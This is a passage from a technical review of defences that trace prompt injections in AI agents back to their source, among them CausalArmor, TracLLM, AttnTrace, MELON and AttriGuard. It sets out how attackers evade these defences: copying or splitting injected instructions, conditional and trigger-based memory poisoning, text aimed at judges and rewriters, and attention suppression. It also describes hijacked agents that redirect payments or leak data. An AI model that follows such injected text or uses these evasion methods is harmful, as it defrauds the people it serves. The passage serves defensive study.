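CausalArmor should be vulnerable to copies of an injected instruction because it relies on leave-one-out scores. In the earlier example, where a web page made the agent propose emailing out the supplier list, the page scored 40 and the user's request scored 1. If a second page carried the same instruction, removing either page might lower the log-probability by only 0.5. Both pages would then score lower than the request, and the email would go out. Kim and colleagues argue that an attack usually needs one decisive passage, but this doesn't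 prevent the problem because every copy can be decisive.

This prediction comes from the formula, not from an experiment. If it is right, scoring all the untrusted texts as one group would fix the problem, since removing both pages would again cause a drop of about 40. Grouping wouldn't help with the supplier note, though, because the file is trusted and would stay in the context.

### Five copies in a long document

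Wang and colleagues tested how well each measure finds copies. They took 100 documents from each of three datasets, with average lengths between about 10,600 and 18,400 words. At five random places in each document, they inserted an instruction to answer a question wrongly. They divided each document into 100-word passages and took the five that each measure ranked as most responsible for the wrong answer. Precision is the share of those five that contained some of the injected text. *AttnTrace* reports results for its own method on the same data, and all figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

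| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
| Each text alone | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 |
| Context-Cite | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 |
| Shapley value, 5 random orders | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| Shapley value, 20 random orders | 0.93–0.98 | 1,703–4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 |

Context-Cite deletes random sets of passages and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output's probability.

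Leave-one-out did somewhat better than guessing, which would have given a precision of around 0.05, but four out of five of the passages it flagged were harmless. It also took several minutes because it reruns the model for every passage. Testing each text alone did almost as well as the best methods with about a hundredth of TracLLM's computation. This case was easy for that method because every copy was enough on its own to produce the wrong answer.

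Recall, the share of malicious passages that a method finds, was lower, at 0.77 to 0.84 for TracLLM and 0.78 to 0.85 for AttnTrace. This is mostly due to the set-up, because some copies ran across the boundary between two passages, so there were about six malicious passages on average and only five guesses.

TracLLM's advantage is clearer with fewer copies. With one injected instruction, it found 93% of the malicious passages, compared with 84% for testing each text alone. With one false document planted in a searchable collection, the figures were 92% and 78%. When five of the 50 documents the model read were false ones planted this way, leave-one-out again did poorly, with a precision of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for TracLLM and 0.89 to 0.96 for AttnTrace.

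In all these experiments, the attacker chose a wrong answer, so the planted texts are generally the only ones that support it. A method that simply flags every text agreeing with the output would do very well on them, but on the supplier note it would flag the company's own file along with the web page. High precision in these experiments is therefore good evidence that a method can find texts planted to support a false answer, but weak evidence about how it would treat an untrusted text that agrees with a trusted one.

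### TracLLM's group search

Exact Shapley values for 200 texts would require running the model on every possible subset, so testers sample random orders instead. Even this is slow. For a document of 40,000 words, ordinary sampling cost 18 times as much as TracLLM, which saves time by scoring groups of texts. K is the number of texts it reports. With 200 texts and K = 5, it works like this:

1. It halves the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups, which here gives eight groups of 25 texts.
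2. It estimates a Shapley value for each group as if the group were one text.
3. It keeps the K groups with the highest values and discards the rest.
4. It halves each remaining group and returns to step 2, until every group is a single text.

This takes six rounds of at most ten groups each, so one random order needs about 60 model runs instead of 200. The later runs also use much shorter contexts.

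TracLLM also averages only the highest 20% of a text's contributions. A redundant text makes a difference only in the orders where it arrives before the other copies, so including the remaining orders would lower its average. With five redundant texts, each comes first in a fifth of the orders, so its score rises from 0.2 to about 1. On one dataset with five planted documents, this change raised precision from as low as 0.78 to 0.90. TracLLM then repeats the search using leave-one-out and using each text alone, and keeps the highest of the three scores for each text.

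Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values reports every responsible text if those texts are either all redundant or all joint and K is at least as large as their number. A group with no responsible text never changes whether the output appears, so its Shapley value is 0. A group with a redundant text changes whether the output appears when it is added first, and a group with a joint text does so when it is added last, so both have positive values. There can't be more groups with positive values than responsible texts, so if K is at least that number, the search never discards a group that contains a responsible text.

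An investigator doesn't know in advance how many texts are responsible for an output, and an attacker can plant more than K. If the planted texts are copies, the investigator can remove the K reported texts, check whether the output still appears, and search again if it does. Wang and colleagues tried this with ten copies and K = 5. It took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the malicious passages, and the attack success rate fell from 79% to 1%.

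Setting K too small should do more damage with joint texts. Once the search discards one part of a split instruction, the other parts can no longer produce the output, so every group scores about 0 and the final choice is close to random. This follows from the algorithm, but the published tests with joint texts didn't check it, because they used at most four parts and reported at least five texts.

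The proof also doesn't cover outputs that need k of m texts, and the search can fail on these even if K is large enough. Suppose the output needs any two of three planted texts, and the first two fall in the same group. That group produces the output alone, so the group with the third text never changes the output, scores 0 and may be discarded by the search. The investigator then removes the two reported texts, sees the output disappear and stops. The third text stays in the store, and an attacker needs to plant only one more text like it to produce the output again.

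The theorem also assumes exact Shapley values and a model that either produces the output or doesn't, while the software samples 20 orders and works with probabilities. The theorem guarantees only that the list will include the texts responsible for the output. With K = 5 and a single planted text, at least four of the five reported texts were not planted.

### Attention and dilution

*AttnTrace* avoids most of the reruns by using the model's attention weights. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that earlier token contributes to the model's internal representation of the current one. A tester can feed the context and the finished output into the model and see which texts received the most weight when the model processed the output.

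Within each attention calculation the weights add up to 1, so copies compete with each other. If ten tokens look identical to the model, they receive equal weights, and none can get more than a tenth of the total. This is the dilution problem, and it resembles the way that Shapley values shrink with the number of copies. *AttnTrace* derives an upper limit on the largest weight among m relevant tokens, which simplifies to

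largest weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) · exp(−s·√m))

where s is larger the more the tokens differ in the model's internal representation. If the tokens are identical, s is 0 and the limit is 1/m. The limit soon loses its force as they become less alike. For ten tokens, it rises from 0.10 at s = 0 to 0.72 at s = 1, and for a hundred tokens at s = 1 it is above 0.99. So the formula only guarantees dilution for copies that are nearly identical inside the model.

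Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced clean documents in a context with the same number of false ones, to keep the length constant. The highest attention weight on the false documents fell steadily as their number grew.

AttnTrace reduces dilution by subsampling. It draws a random 40% of the texts, scores each one, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. With five copies, a sample contains two on average. Each copy appears in about 12 of the 30 samples and is the only copy in one or two of those.

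The score for a text is the average weight of its five most attended tokens. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and averaging over the whole text would dilute their high weights. On the documents with five copies, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.96 to 0.99, against 0.72 to 0.81 for averaging all the attention weights without either technique.

The method needs access to a model's internal weights, which companies don't provide for closed models, so the experiments on outputs from GPT-5 and other closed models used Llama 3.1 8B as the scoring model. Recall for these models stayed between 0.87 and 0.92 on documents with three copies of the injected instruction. An attacker might also try to lower the attention weights on purpose, which is a separate problem from dilution.

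### Instructions split into parts

Wang and colleagues also tested two planted texts that worked only together. In the prompt injection version, one text contained a harmless-looking fact and the other contained an instruction to answer with that fact. This attack worked 65% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, and a second version that used false documents worked 75% of the time.

Testing each text alone, which had worked very well on copies, found only 14% of the malicious passages in the first version and 36% in the second. TracLLM found 95% and 91%. In the later *AttnTrace* paper's comparison, AttnTrace found 98% and 99%, taking 21 and 9 seconds, while TracLLM took 389 and 150. Both methods had a precision of about 0.4, close to the maximum possible with two planted texts and five guesses.

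In a harder test, each injected instruction was split into four texts scattered through the document. The table gives AttnTrace's results when it returned five passages and when it returned ten.

| Dataset | Precision, 5 named | Recall, 5 named | Precision, 10 named | Recall, 10 named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| QMSum | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

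Listing ten passages catches nearly all the parts, but every list also includes more than five innocent passages. That may be acceptable for an investigator who can read ten short passages, but not for software that deletes everything on the list.

RAGOrigin, another traceback method, scores each text independently. Its precision on five copies was 0.98 to 0.99, level with AttnTrace's, and it took less than half the time. On the split instructions, its precision fell to between 0.32 and 0.33. A company that looked only at the results on copies would have had good reason to choose RAGOrigin, and an attacker could then have largely evaded it by splitting the instruction.

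AttnTrace's success is a little surprising because subsampling puts all four parts in the same sample only about 2.6% of the time. It probably succeeds because it supplies the finished output and measures where the model's attention goes, rather than testing whether a sample would produce that output. A part can attract attention even when the others are missing.

These results come from an artificial setting. Current models mostly resisted the split instructions when they also had a user's instruction to follow, so the researchers removed the user's instruction. The target was again GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model by current standards. It is still unclear how well AttnTrace would find the parts of a split instruction in the record of an agent with a real task, several tools and its own earlier reasoning in the context.

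### When repetition does harm

If Marlow's page only repeats what the file already states, a finding of no influence may be correct, even if an attacker wrote the page. The note gives 4471 and the payment goes to the same account with or without the page. Flagging it would be a false alarm, and such alarms would be common because accurate web pages often agree with a company's records. The experiments on TracLLM and AttnTrace don't test an untrusted text beside a trusted one that agrees with it, so we have to reason about when such repetition does harm.

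The reassuring answer depends on the file being an independent source. If the accounts staff copied the number from Marlow's page, the page caused the note through the file. The same thing can happen without human involvement. Suppose an agent reads the page on Monday and saves the number, then reads both the saved note and the page on Thursday. Removing the page from Thursday's context does not change the output, because the saved note repeats the number. Lewis's theory handles such cases by tracing a chain of dependence from the page to the saved note, and from the saved note to Thursday's output. A tester has to trace the same chain, including the session in which the agent first saved the number.

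Text that repeats trusted sources can also add a new claim. Suppose the page gives the correct account number and adds a telephone number for confirming changes to Marlow's bank details, and the agent copies both into its note. If the telephone number belongs to the attacker, the company's obvious way to check a future change of account is now a call to the attacker. A score for the whole note mixes the account number, which a trusted source also gives, with the telephone number, which comes only from the page. Wang and colleagues propose breaking long outputs into separate factual statements and tracing each one. That would be enough here, because ordinary leave-one-out gives the page a high score when the tester scores the telephone number separately.

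False corroboration is harder to test for. The supplier file might mark 4471 as unconfirmed because it came from a phone call that nobody checked. After reading the page, the agent writes in its note that Marlow's website confirms the number. Without the page, the note would give the same number with a warning. A judge that compares only the account numbers would report no influence, although the page removed the warning that might have made somebody check.

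The effect is larger if the company lets the agent pay a new account only when two sources agree. The payment then requires both the file and the page, so leave-one-out detects the page. If the attacker plants a second page, any two of the three texts are enough, and both leave-one-out and testing each text alone return 0 for all of them. Removing both pages together would still reveal their influence, but not whether they are independent of each other, which the two-source rule was meant to ensure. One person can write both pages, or copy the number from a leaked version of the file. To check for independence, the company would need to know who could have written each text.

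Finally, the file may change while the page stays the same. If the accounts staff later correct the file to 2093, a saved note that cites the website for 4471 no longer has trusted support, and the earlier finding of no influence is no longer a reason to keep the note.

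## Text that acts only under certain conditions

A counterfactual run measures a text's effect on one occasion. If the text changes the agent's behaviour only under a condition that is absent from that run, the test correctly finds no influence, but the text may still strongly influence a later run in which the condition is met.

Sometimes the text states the condition. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies an injection as conditional if its text makes the harmful behaviour depend on something not yet settled, excluding ordinary preconditions of the user's task. Influence tests need a wider category, because a text with no stated condition may still work only during a particular task. For example, a false account number for Marlow Paper has no effect while the agent is booking a flight.

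An injection can work on models that resist direct orders if it tells them to act only under a certain condition. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) compared the same goals written as direct orders and as instructions to act after a later event. Grok-4.20 never carried out the direct version, but it carried out the conditional one 34.2% of the time, and it almost always waited for the event. Llama 3.1 70B also resisted nearly all direct orders but was among the models most susceptible to the conditional version. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B often acted straight away, and fewer than half of the successful injections stayed fully dormant until the event. A test run when Grok first read the text would usually have missed the injection, because Grok had not yet acted on it.

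### MELON's masked run

Most of the tests described so far change the untrusted text. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the user's request instead. The premise is that a hijacked agent is working on the attacker's task, so it should propose much the same action whatever the user wanted. An agent working on the user's task should behave differently without the request.

At each step, MELON works like this:

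1. The agent proposes its next action in the normal way.
2. The system builds a second context. It replaces the user's request with a fixed neutral prompt, deletes the agent's earlier messages and tool calls, and merges all the tool results so far into one block. The neutral prompt asks for a summary of the content and tells the model to carry out any instructions in it.
3. The model responds to this masked context. The system adds any tool calls it makes to a cache, which it keeps until the task ends.
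4. The system turns each call into a short description and each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares every call in the real run with every call in the cache.
5. If any pair has a similarity above 0.8, the system stops the agent before the call executes.

MELON uses a neutral prompt because deleting the user's request let the model make arbitrary calls suggested by the tool results. The cache accounts for differences in timing, since the agent may finish part of the user's task before following the injection in the real run but follows it immediately in the masked run. MELON compares only tool calls because the surrounding prose differs between runs even when the calls match. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole responses with GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate of their strongest attack rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

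Raising an alarm whenever the masked run makes any tool call would be simpler, but it would interrupt harmless work. Many injections that succeed on the masked agent fail on the real one, which has a user's task to follow.

Zhu and colleagues tested four static attacks on 629 AgentDojo cases. The attack success rates below are averages over the four attacks, and the last two columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack.

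| Agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 80.41% | 68.04% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 57.73% | 50.52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 74.88% | 63.92% |

With GPT-4o, MELON raised a false alarm on nine of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues fairly argue that these tasks are real security risks, but MELON would still be unusable for someone who wants an agent to carry out an online to-do list.

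Later static tests of MELON gave mixed results. Tests by He and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 0.26% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but 10.46% with Llama 3.3 70B, not far below the 15.48% they found with no defence. Zhang and colleagues found rates below 2% on three other models, but the agents completed only 28% to 41% of users' tasks under attack, partly because MELON ends the task when it raises an alarm.

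### The independence assumption

MELON's central assumption is that, when an attack succeeds,

P(next action | request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)

In words, once we know what the tools returned, also knowing the user's request and the agent's earlier actions barely helps us predict what the agent will do. For harmless work, the left side should be much larger than the right.

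A task-dependent effect violates this assumption. Suppose Marlow's page steers the agent to account 4471 only when the task involves paying Marlow, so that the agent writes 4471 with probability 0.60 when it has the user's request and 0.001 when it doesn't. The left side is then 600 times the right, which is the pattern that MELON classifies as harmless.

Some text on a page causes an action only together with the user's request. MELON misses this text because it tests whether untrusted text is enough to produce the action without the request. Leave-one-out tests whether the action needs the text, so it detects this case.

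The cache helps with delayed text only when the text acts late in the real run but immediately in the masked one, because the call is then already in the cache when the agent proposes it. If the text's effect depends on the request or on something the agent did earlier, the masked run may never make the call.

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal needed only a written answer, which MELON doesn't check. Ten involved a mild form of dependence on earlier steps. The real agent had already fetched some information that the attacker's task required and reused it, while the masked agent fetched it again, so their calls didn't match. In the other eight, the agent invented either the information or a tool that didn't exist.

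They also derive an error bound for a version of MELON that averages over n different masking prompts. If θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the expected similarity between the real and masked actions in an attack, then

P(miss) ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 prompts, the formula limits the chance of missing the attack to about 0.0003. But it applies only if μ is above θ, which is probably not true for a task-dependent text, because all 100 prompts remove the request the text depends on, however they are worded. If μ were 0.1, the same inequality would limit the chance of catching the attack to exp(−32), or about one in 10¹⁴, and adding more prompts would lower that limit further.

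### Calls that exist only because of the user's task

Attacks like this don't need a stated condition. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built 183 injection tests from three benchmarks that originally measured only how well agents do their work. They separate attacks that add an action from "action-deflection" attacks, which redirect an action the task already requires. Of the 183 attacks, 104 were action-deflection attacks.

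In one example, a user asks the agent to request dinner money from friends who haven't paid. The agent reads the user's note, which puts Jamie's share at $31, and then a payment history that contains text from other people. The attacker controls the note on one payment in that history and wants the agent to request $300 from Jamie.

MELON's masked run replaces the user's request to collect dinner money with a neutral prompt. The model may still follow planted text that reads as an order, but it may just summarise text that reads as information relevant only to someone already preparing the payment requests. In that case, the altered call never enters the cache, so MELON lets it through in the real run.

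Wang and colleagues give this as the reason MELON can miss action-deflection attacks. On their benchmarks, 26% to 35% of attacks refined by repeated trial got past MELON. They base the explanation on MELON's mechanism and on representative successful runs, and they don't count how many misses it accounts for. Across the defences they tested on AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps, action-deflection attacks generally succeeded more often than attacks that added an action. This result fits their explanation but could also have other causes, since a changed argument is harder for many kinds of defence to detect than an extra call.

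The problem also affects CausalArmor, which flags a text only if it scores higher than the user's request. The page did so in the earlier example, where it made the agent email out the supplier list. If the page did this only during payment tasks, removing the request would make the email about as unlikely as removing the page would, so the request and the page would get about the same score. At the default margin of 0, whether the email went out would then depend on small errors in the scores. A larger margin would flag the page, but also more harmless texts. This follows from the formula, but Kim and colleagues didn't test it.

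### Three reference runs for the supplier note

For conditional text, the choice of reference run (the altered run that a tester compares with the real one) matters more than how the tester scores the difference. We return to the version of the supplier note in which the file lists 2093 and the page steers the agent to 4471 only if the task concerns paying Marlow. The table gives the results we should expect from three reference runs, with two simpler cases for comparison.

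| Change in the reference run | Sign of an attack | Page orders the agent to email out the supplier list | Page changes the account number only in a payment task | User told the agent to take the number from the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the user's request | The same call appears | Alarm | No alarm (a miss) | No alarm |
| Remove the page | The call changes or disappears | Alarm | Alarm | False alarm |
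| Weaken the page | The call changes or disappears | Alarm | Alarm if the rewriting removes the steering | No alarm |

Removing the page catches the conditional effect because the request stays in place, so the condition holds in both runs and only the page differs. This also works if the condition depends on the date, a saved note or the agent's earlier actions, as long as the tester keeps all of these unchanged. The tester doesn't need to know what the condition is, which is a large advantage.

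The last column shows that an honest lookup looks the same as an attack. AttriGuard avoids that false alarm by weakening the page while keeping the request, but the rewriting may not remove a conditional effect. The level 2 rewriting in AttriGuard's main experiments leaves reasons in place, and a sentence linking a situation to an action resembles a reason more than a command, so some of its force may survive.

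AgentSentry uses both kinds of comparison. Zhang and colleagues write that the masked comparison alone "cannot establish takeover", so an immediate alarm also requires the comparison that keeps the request, which is the right test for a conditional effect. But the model chooses which passages to remove during the probe, when it can't see the request, so it may overlook text that matters only to the user's task. In a case study on the agent platform OpenClaw, AgentSentry raised no alarm in seven of 120 attacked workflows, and in four of those the probe had produced no usable passage.

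In Zhang and colleagues' longer runs, AgentSentry let through 11 of 96 attacks, CausalArmor 37 and AttriGuard 71. MELON let through 32, but it kept the number that low only by withholding the message the user had asked for, so it completed none of the tasks. AgentSentry protected best when the gap between the text and the action was short. Only some of the 96 attacks are conditional, so these totals are only rough evidence of how well the defenses handle conditional attacks. But they show that keeping the user's request in the reference run isn't enough by itself to stop the attacks.

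In an after-the-fact test, an incomplete record can hide the effect even if the investigator removes the right text. Because a model's output varies between runs, the investigator reruns the agent several times with the page and several times without it. If the reconstructed context lacks something the condition depends on, such as the original date, both sets of runs will give 2093 and the page will look harmless. The investigator should therefore first check that replaying the unaltered record gives 4471 about as often as expected. If it never does, the replay is probably missing something, and the investigator can't conclude anything about the page from agreement between the two sets of runs.

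### Triggered entries in memory

An agent with long-term memory usually searches that memory for entries related to the current request and adds the best matches to the context. An attacker can use this search as the condition. *AgentPoison* (2024) describes planted entries that the search is very likely to return when a request contains a chosen trigger. Across three agents, which handled driving, question answering and health records, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the memory and changed performance on requests without the trigger by less than 1%.

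A causal-influence test on an ordinary request misses adversarial entries that the search returns only under certain conditions. Those entries aren't in the context, so removing them doesn't change the output. A company that compared its agent's average performance before and after the entries were added would also see almost no difference.

Planted text is much easier to find once the trigger has fired. *AttnTrace* reports a test on the health-records agent, with three planted entries in its memory and 50 entries retrieved for each request. The method listed five entries each time, and these always included all three planted ones. Recall was therefore 1.0, and precision was 0.60, the highest possible when only three of the five listed entries can be planted. Removing the five listed entries cut the attack success rate from 93% to 3%. With four other ways of choosing the trigger, recall was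 between 0.94 and 1.0, and removal cut success rates from 76–89% to 2–7%.

Traceback works here because the record already contains the request with its trigger, the retrieved entries and the harmful output, so the investigator doesn't have to guess the condition. Measuring the success rate after removal also suits conditional text, because this counterfactual test removes the entries but keeps the triggering request.

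But someone must first notice that the output is harmful. *AttnTrace* assumes this has happened, for example through a user's complaint, a fact-checking system or a detector. Running the method on ordinary outputs can't reveal dormant entries, because it always lists a fixed number of texts, whether or not any are malicious. On an ordinary request, it would list five harmless entries, and the planted ones usually wouldn't be among the candidates.

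### Testing more contexts

To check whether the supplier note is safe to keep, the company could replay 300 past requests with and without it. If the note never makes a harmful difference in these tests, the company can be 95% confident that it would do so in at most about 1% of similar requests (roughly 3 divided by the number of requests tested). At 10,000 requests a year, that still allows about 100 bad outcomes.

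Such a sample can easily miss a rare condition. If the condition holds in one request in a thousand, there is a 74% chance that it holds in none of 300 randomly chosen requests. The text may also fail to act when the condition does hold. If the condition holds in one request in a hundred and the text then has a success rate like Grok's 34.2%, the company would need about 875 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once.

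Choosing the requests with the most at stake makes better use of the same effort. If payments are 2% of requests, a random sample of 300 will contain about six, too few to test payments well. Replaying 300 payments would support the 1% limit for payments, but would show nothing about other requests, which may matter less.

For entries that reach the agent through a memory search, the company can also start by checking which past requests would have retrieved an entry. This takes much less computation than rerunning the agent, and an entry can't directly influence a request that doesn't retrieve it, so the company can concentrate the paired runs on requests that do. If almost none do, the entry may be harmless and obscure, or it may depend on a trigger that hasn't appeared yet, and the company can't tell which from past requests.

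The calculations also assume that future requests resemble the sample. That is reasonable for an accidental error in a note, but an attacker chooses the condition and may be able to bring it about. If a condition has never occurred in the company's records, its measured frequency will be zero no matter how many of them the company replays, yet it could still occur during an attack. Sampling more contexts can find broad conditions and put an upper limit on how often a text does harm in ordinary use. It can't show that a text is inert, because the tester would have to include the right condition without knowing what it is.

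## Text aimed at the model that scores or judges influence

Most influence tests use a language model, for example to rewrite a web page, compare two actions or compute how likely an output was. That model often reads the attacker's text, so the attacker may be able to both steer the agent and corrupt the measurement.

| Part of the test | Untrusted text it sees | How an error hides an attack | How an error causes a false alarm |
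|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter (AttriGuard) | Each tool result | The steering survives the rewriting, so both runs propose the same call | The rewriting loses a fact the agent needed |
| Judge (AttriGuard) | Whatever the agent copied into its proposed call | It accepts an argument that the attacker changed | It rejects a harmless difference in wording |
| Scoring model (CausalArmor, TracLLM, AttnTrace) | The context and the output | It gives the attacker's text too low a score | It gives a harmless text too high a score |
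| The agent's own citations | The whole context | They leave out the attacker's text | They name a harmless text |

### Asking a model to cite its sources

Self-citation takes the least computation of any way to trace an output. Wang and colleagues, who built TracLLM, tested self-citation by numbering the texts in a context, showing a model the question, the texts and the answer, and asking it to list the five texts that mattered most. On long documents with five copies of an injected instruction, Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 0.21 to 0.25, so roughly four in five of the passages it cited were harmless.

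Nothing in the documents was aimed at the citing step, though the result looks like a successful attack on the citations. GPT-4o reached 0.63 to 0.83 on the same task, so much of the failure came from using a small model.

To measure manipulation separately, the researchers added a line about citation to each planted text and tested GPT-4o again. In the injected instructions, this line gave a false number for the passage containing them, and in the false documents, it was a request not to cite them.

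| Dataset | Planted text | Precision, original text | Precision, with the added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Instruction | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| NarrativeQA | Instruction | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| QMSum | Instruction | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| NQ | False document | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | False document | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| MS-MARCO | False document | 0.77 | 0.37 |

The line did more damage on the false documents, where self-citation had looked best. Without the line, self-citation with GPT-4o matched TracLLM on two of those datasets and beat it on HotpotQA (0.88 against 0.80). A company that compared the two methods only on ordinary attacks could reasonably have chosen self-citation, which needs far less computation.

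The researchers wrote the added lines by hand and didn't optimise them, so these figures don't show how much a determined attacker could achieve. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may be less likely to follow such requests. TracLLM's precision is the same here as in the main experiment, so the researchers apparently didn't rerun it on the modified texts. However, a request about citation has no obvious way to affect TracLLM, because it measures how likely the output is in different contexts and doesn't involve prompting the model for an opinion.

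A reader can catch some false citations by opening the cited source. If the supplier note cites the supplier file for account number 4471 but the file lists 2093, the reader will see the mismatch. If the file also lists 4471, the citation looks correct even if the number came from the web page.

### Rewriters and judges

AttriGuard's rewriter reads each new tool result without the user's request or the agent's earlier messages. It is prompted to treat the text as inert data and ignore any instructions in it. If the attacker gets the rewriter to leave the text unchanged, the second run is likely to repeat the injected call, and AttriGuard will allow the call.

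The judge receives only the user's request and the calls from the two runs, not the web page. The attacker's words can still reach it if the agent copies them into a call's argument, such as the body of an email or the text of a saved note.

The judge's protection depends on the rewriter working. The judge's prompt describes anything that the second run also did as "BENIGN by definition" and tells the judge not to check whether it makes sense for the task. If the rewriter fails and the second run repeats the attack in slightly different words, the prompt tells the judge to approve it. The judge can also approve a logical step towards the user's goal that the second run didn't take, which avoids needless blocks but gives an attacker another way to get an action approved.

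He et al. found that some of their adaptive attacker's attempts addressed the rewriting and judging stages directly, for instance by asking the rewriter not to alter the text. None of these got past the defence. The few attacks that succeeded pursued a goal that could pass for part of the user's task. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising the limit from 200 to 500 tries per case produced no further successes.

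They attribute this to how little input the auxiliary models, especially the judge, receive. Although the rewriter reads the attacker's text, they argue that its short context and specialised instructions make it harder to hijack than the agent. This is plausible, but they don't report how many attempts targeted either stage. In preliminary trials, giving the judge more context, such as tool documentation and earlier tool calls, brought no stable gains. They don't say whether those trials included text aimed at the judge.

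Their own results also suggest that a short context and a narrow task aren't enough protection. PromptArmor, which prompts a language model to detect and remove injections, has a similarly narrow task, yet adaptive attacks raised the success rate against it from 0% to 30% on Gemini and 41% on Llama 3.3 70B. The difference may be that PromptArmor has to recognise an injection, while AttriGuard's rewriter applies the same changes to everything it reads.

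Kim and colleagues made the opposite choice for CausalArmor, whose cleaning model also receives the user's request and the definition of the proposed tool. The request is trusted, so including it gives the attacker no new place to put text, but it could lend credibility to a false claim that an action serves the user's task. Neither paper reports a test of which choice better resists text aimed at the model.

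He et al. also tried several auxiliary models, and at most about 1% of attacks succeeded with any of them. But these attacks were static, so the results provide little evidence of how easily an attacker could manipulate a weaker model.

Research on judges in other settings is less reassuring. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested models that decide whether an output is harmful. Adversarial changes to the outputs led some judges to classify every harmful output as safe, and style changes alone raised the rate of missed harmful outputs by up to 24 percentage points. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that compare an answer with a reference answer, a task closer to AttriGuard's check. These judges often accepted responses with no real content, such as a single punctuation mark.

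In both studies, the judge read the adversarial text directly. An attacker facing AttriGuard has to get the agent to reproduce the text first, which should be harder. This is easier when the agent is saving a note, because an agent summarising Marlow's page may copy whole sentences from it.

A tester can reduce the judge's role by using ordinary code to compare structured values. Code can extract the account number from two versions of the supplier note and compare the digits. No wording on the web page can make this comparison treat 4471 and 2093 as equal. The judge is then needed only for differences in the surrounding prose, such as a missing warning that the account is unconfirmed.

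### Text that attracts little attention

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can rely on one feature while an explanation method identifies another. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, explain a prediction by changing the input and observing the output. The researchers built a classifier that used race to make decisions about real people. It detected the artificial inputs that the two methods generate and used a harmless feature for those, so the explanations named the harmless feature.

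Attention weights also proved unreliable. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models with a penalty for attending to certain words, such as gendered words in a task about people's occupations. The models learned to give those words very little attention but still used them, and their accuracy hardly fell.

In both studies, the adversary trained the model, which gives much more control than editing a web page. The results therefore show that an explanation can be misleading, but not that an attacker's text can make it misleading.

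*AttnTrace* reports a direct test of the second question. Its method ranks texts by attention, so an attacker would want a text that determines the answer but attracts little attention. The researchers searched for one by minimising

−log P(target answer) + λ · (average attention from the answer to the planted text)

The first part is small when the model is likely to give the attacker's answer, and the second is small when the model's attention to the planted text is low while it generates the answer. The weight λ balances the two and was 100 by default.

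The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions from the NQ dataset. Each context held ten clean documents followed by one planted text. The search could change 20 tokens at the start or end of the planted text over up to 10,000 steps. To make evasion easier, the experiment limited the defender to attention from the model's tenth layer, so the attacker had to suppress attention in only one layer instead of all of them.

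| What the search minimised | Attack success, changes at the start | Attack success, changes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original text) | 90% | 80% |
| First part only | 100% | 98% |
| Attention only | 28% | 62% |
| Both parts | 94% | 98% |

AttnTrace listed one text for each successful attack. In every setting, that text was the planted one, so precision and recall were both 1.0. A random guess would be right one time in eleven. Removing the text cut the attack success rate to 2%, the same as with no attack.

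The researchers conclude that it is hard for a text to determine the answer without attracting attention. When the search minimised both parts of the loss, the attention part was hard to get below 0.3 while keeping the target answer, whereas clean texts typically scored below 0.1. Those values include the weight of 100, so the average attention weights are about 0.003 and 0.001. The attack success rates partly support the conclusion. Minimising attention alone cut the success rate from 90% to 28% when the changes came at the start of the text, but only from 80% to 62% when they came at the end.

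However, the search minimised the average attention over every token in the planted text, while AttnTrace's score averages only the five tokens with the most attention. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, so a text can have a low average and still score highly. An attacker who minimised the top five weights directly might do better, so the perfect result is weaker evidence than it appears.

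Putting the planted text last, which the researchers did to strengthen the attack, may also have made it easier to find. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a text can influence the answer indirectly only through the tokens between them, and here there were almost none. An agent usually writes some reasoning in between. If it reads Marlow's page, writes in its reasoning that the account is 4471 and later copies the number into the note, the note's tokens may attend mostly to the reasoning. A tester would then have to trace the reasoning back to the page as a separate step.

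The planted texts also contained the answer they were meant to produce. A model normally attends to the words it copies, which may be why the search couldn't reduce attention further. An injection that makes an agent delete a file already named in the user's request doesn't require the agent to copy anything from the injected text, so it might be easier to hide. The experiment didn't test this kind of action.

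The experiment was also small. With both parts of the loss and changes at the start of the text, 47 attacks succeeded. The method found all 47, which is compatible with missing up to about 6% of such attacks. Each context contained only one planted text, so the experiment can't show whether a second one could draw attention away from the first. Because the method ranks texts against each other, an attacker only needs to reduce a text's attention below that of the texts that fill the list, not to the level of a typical clean text.

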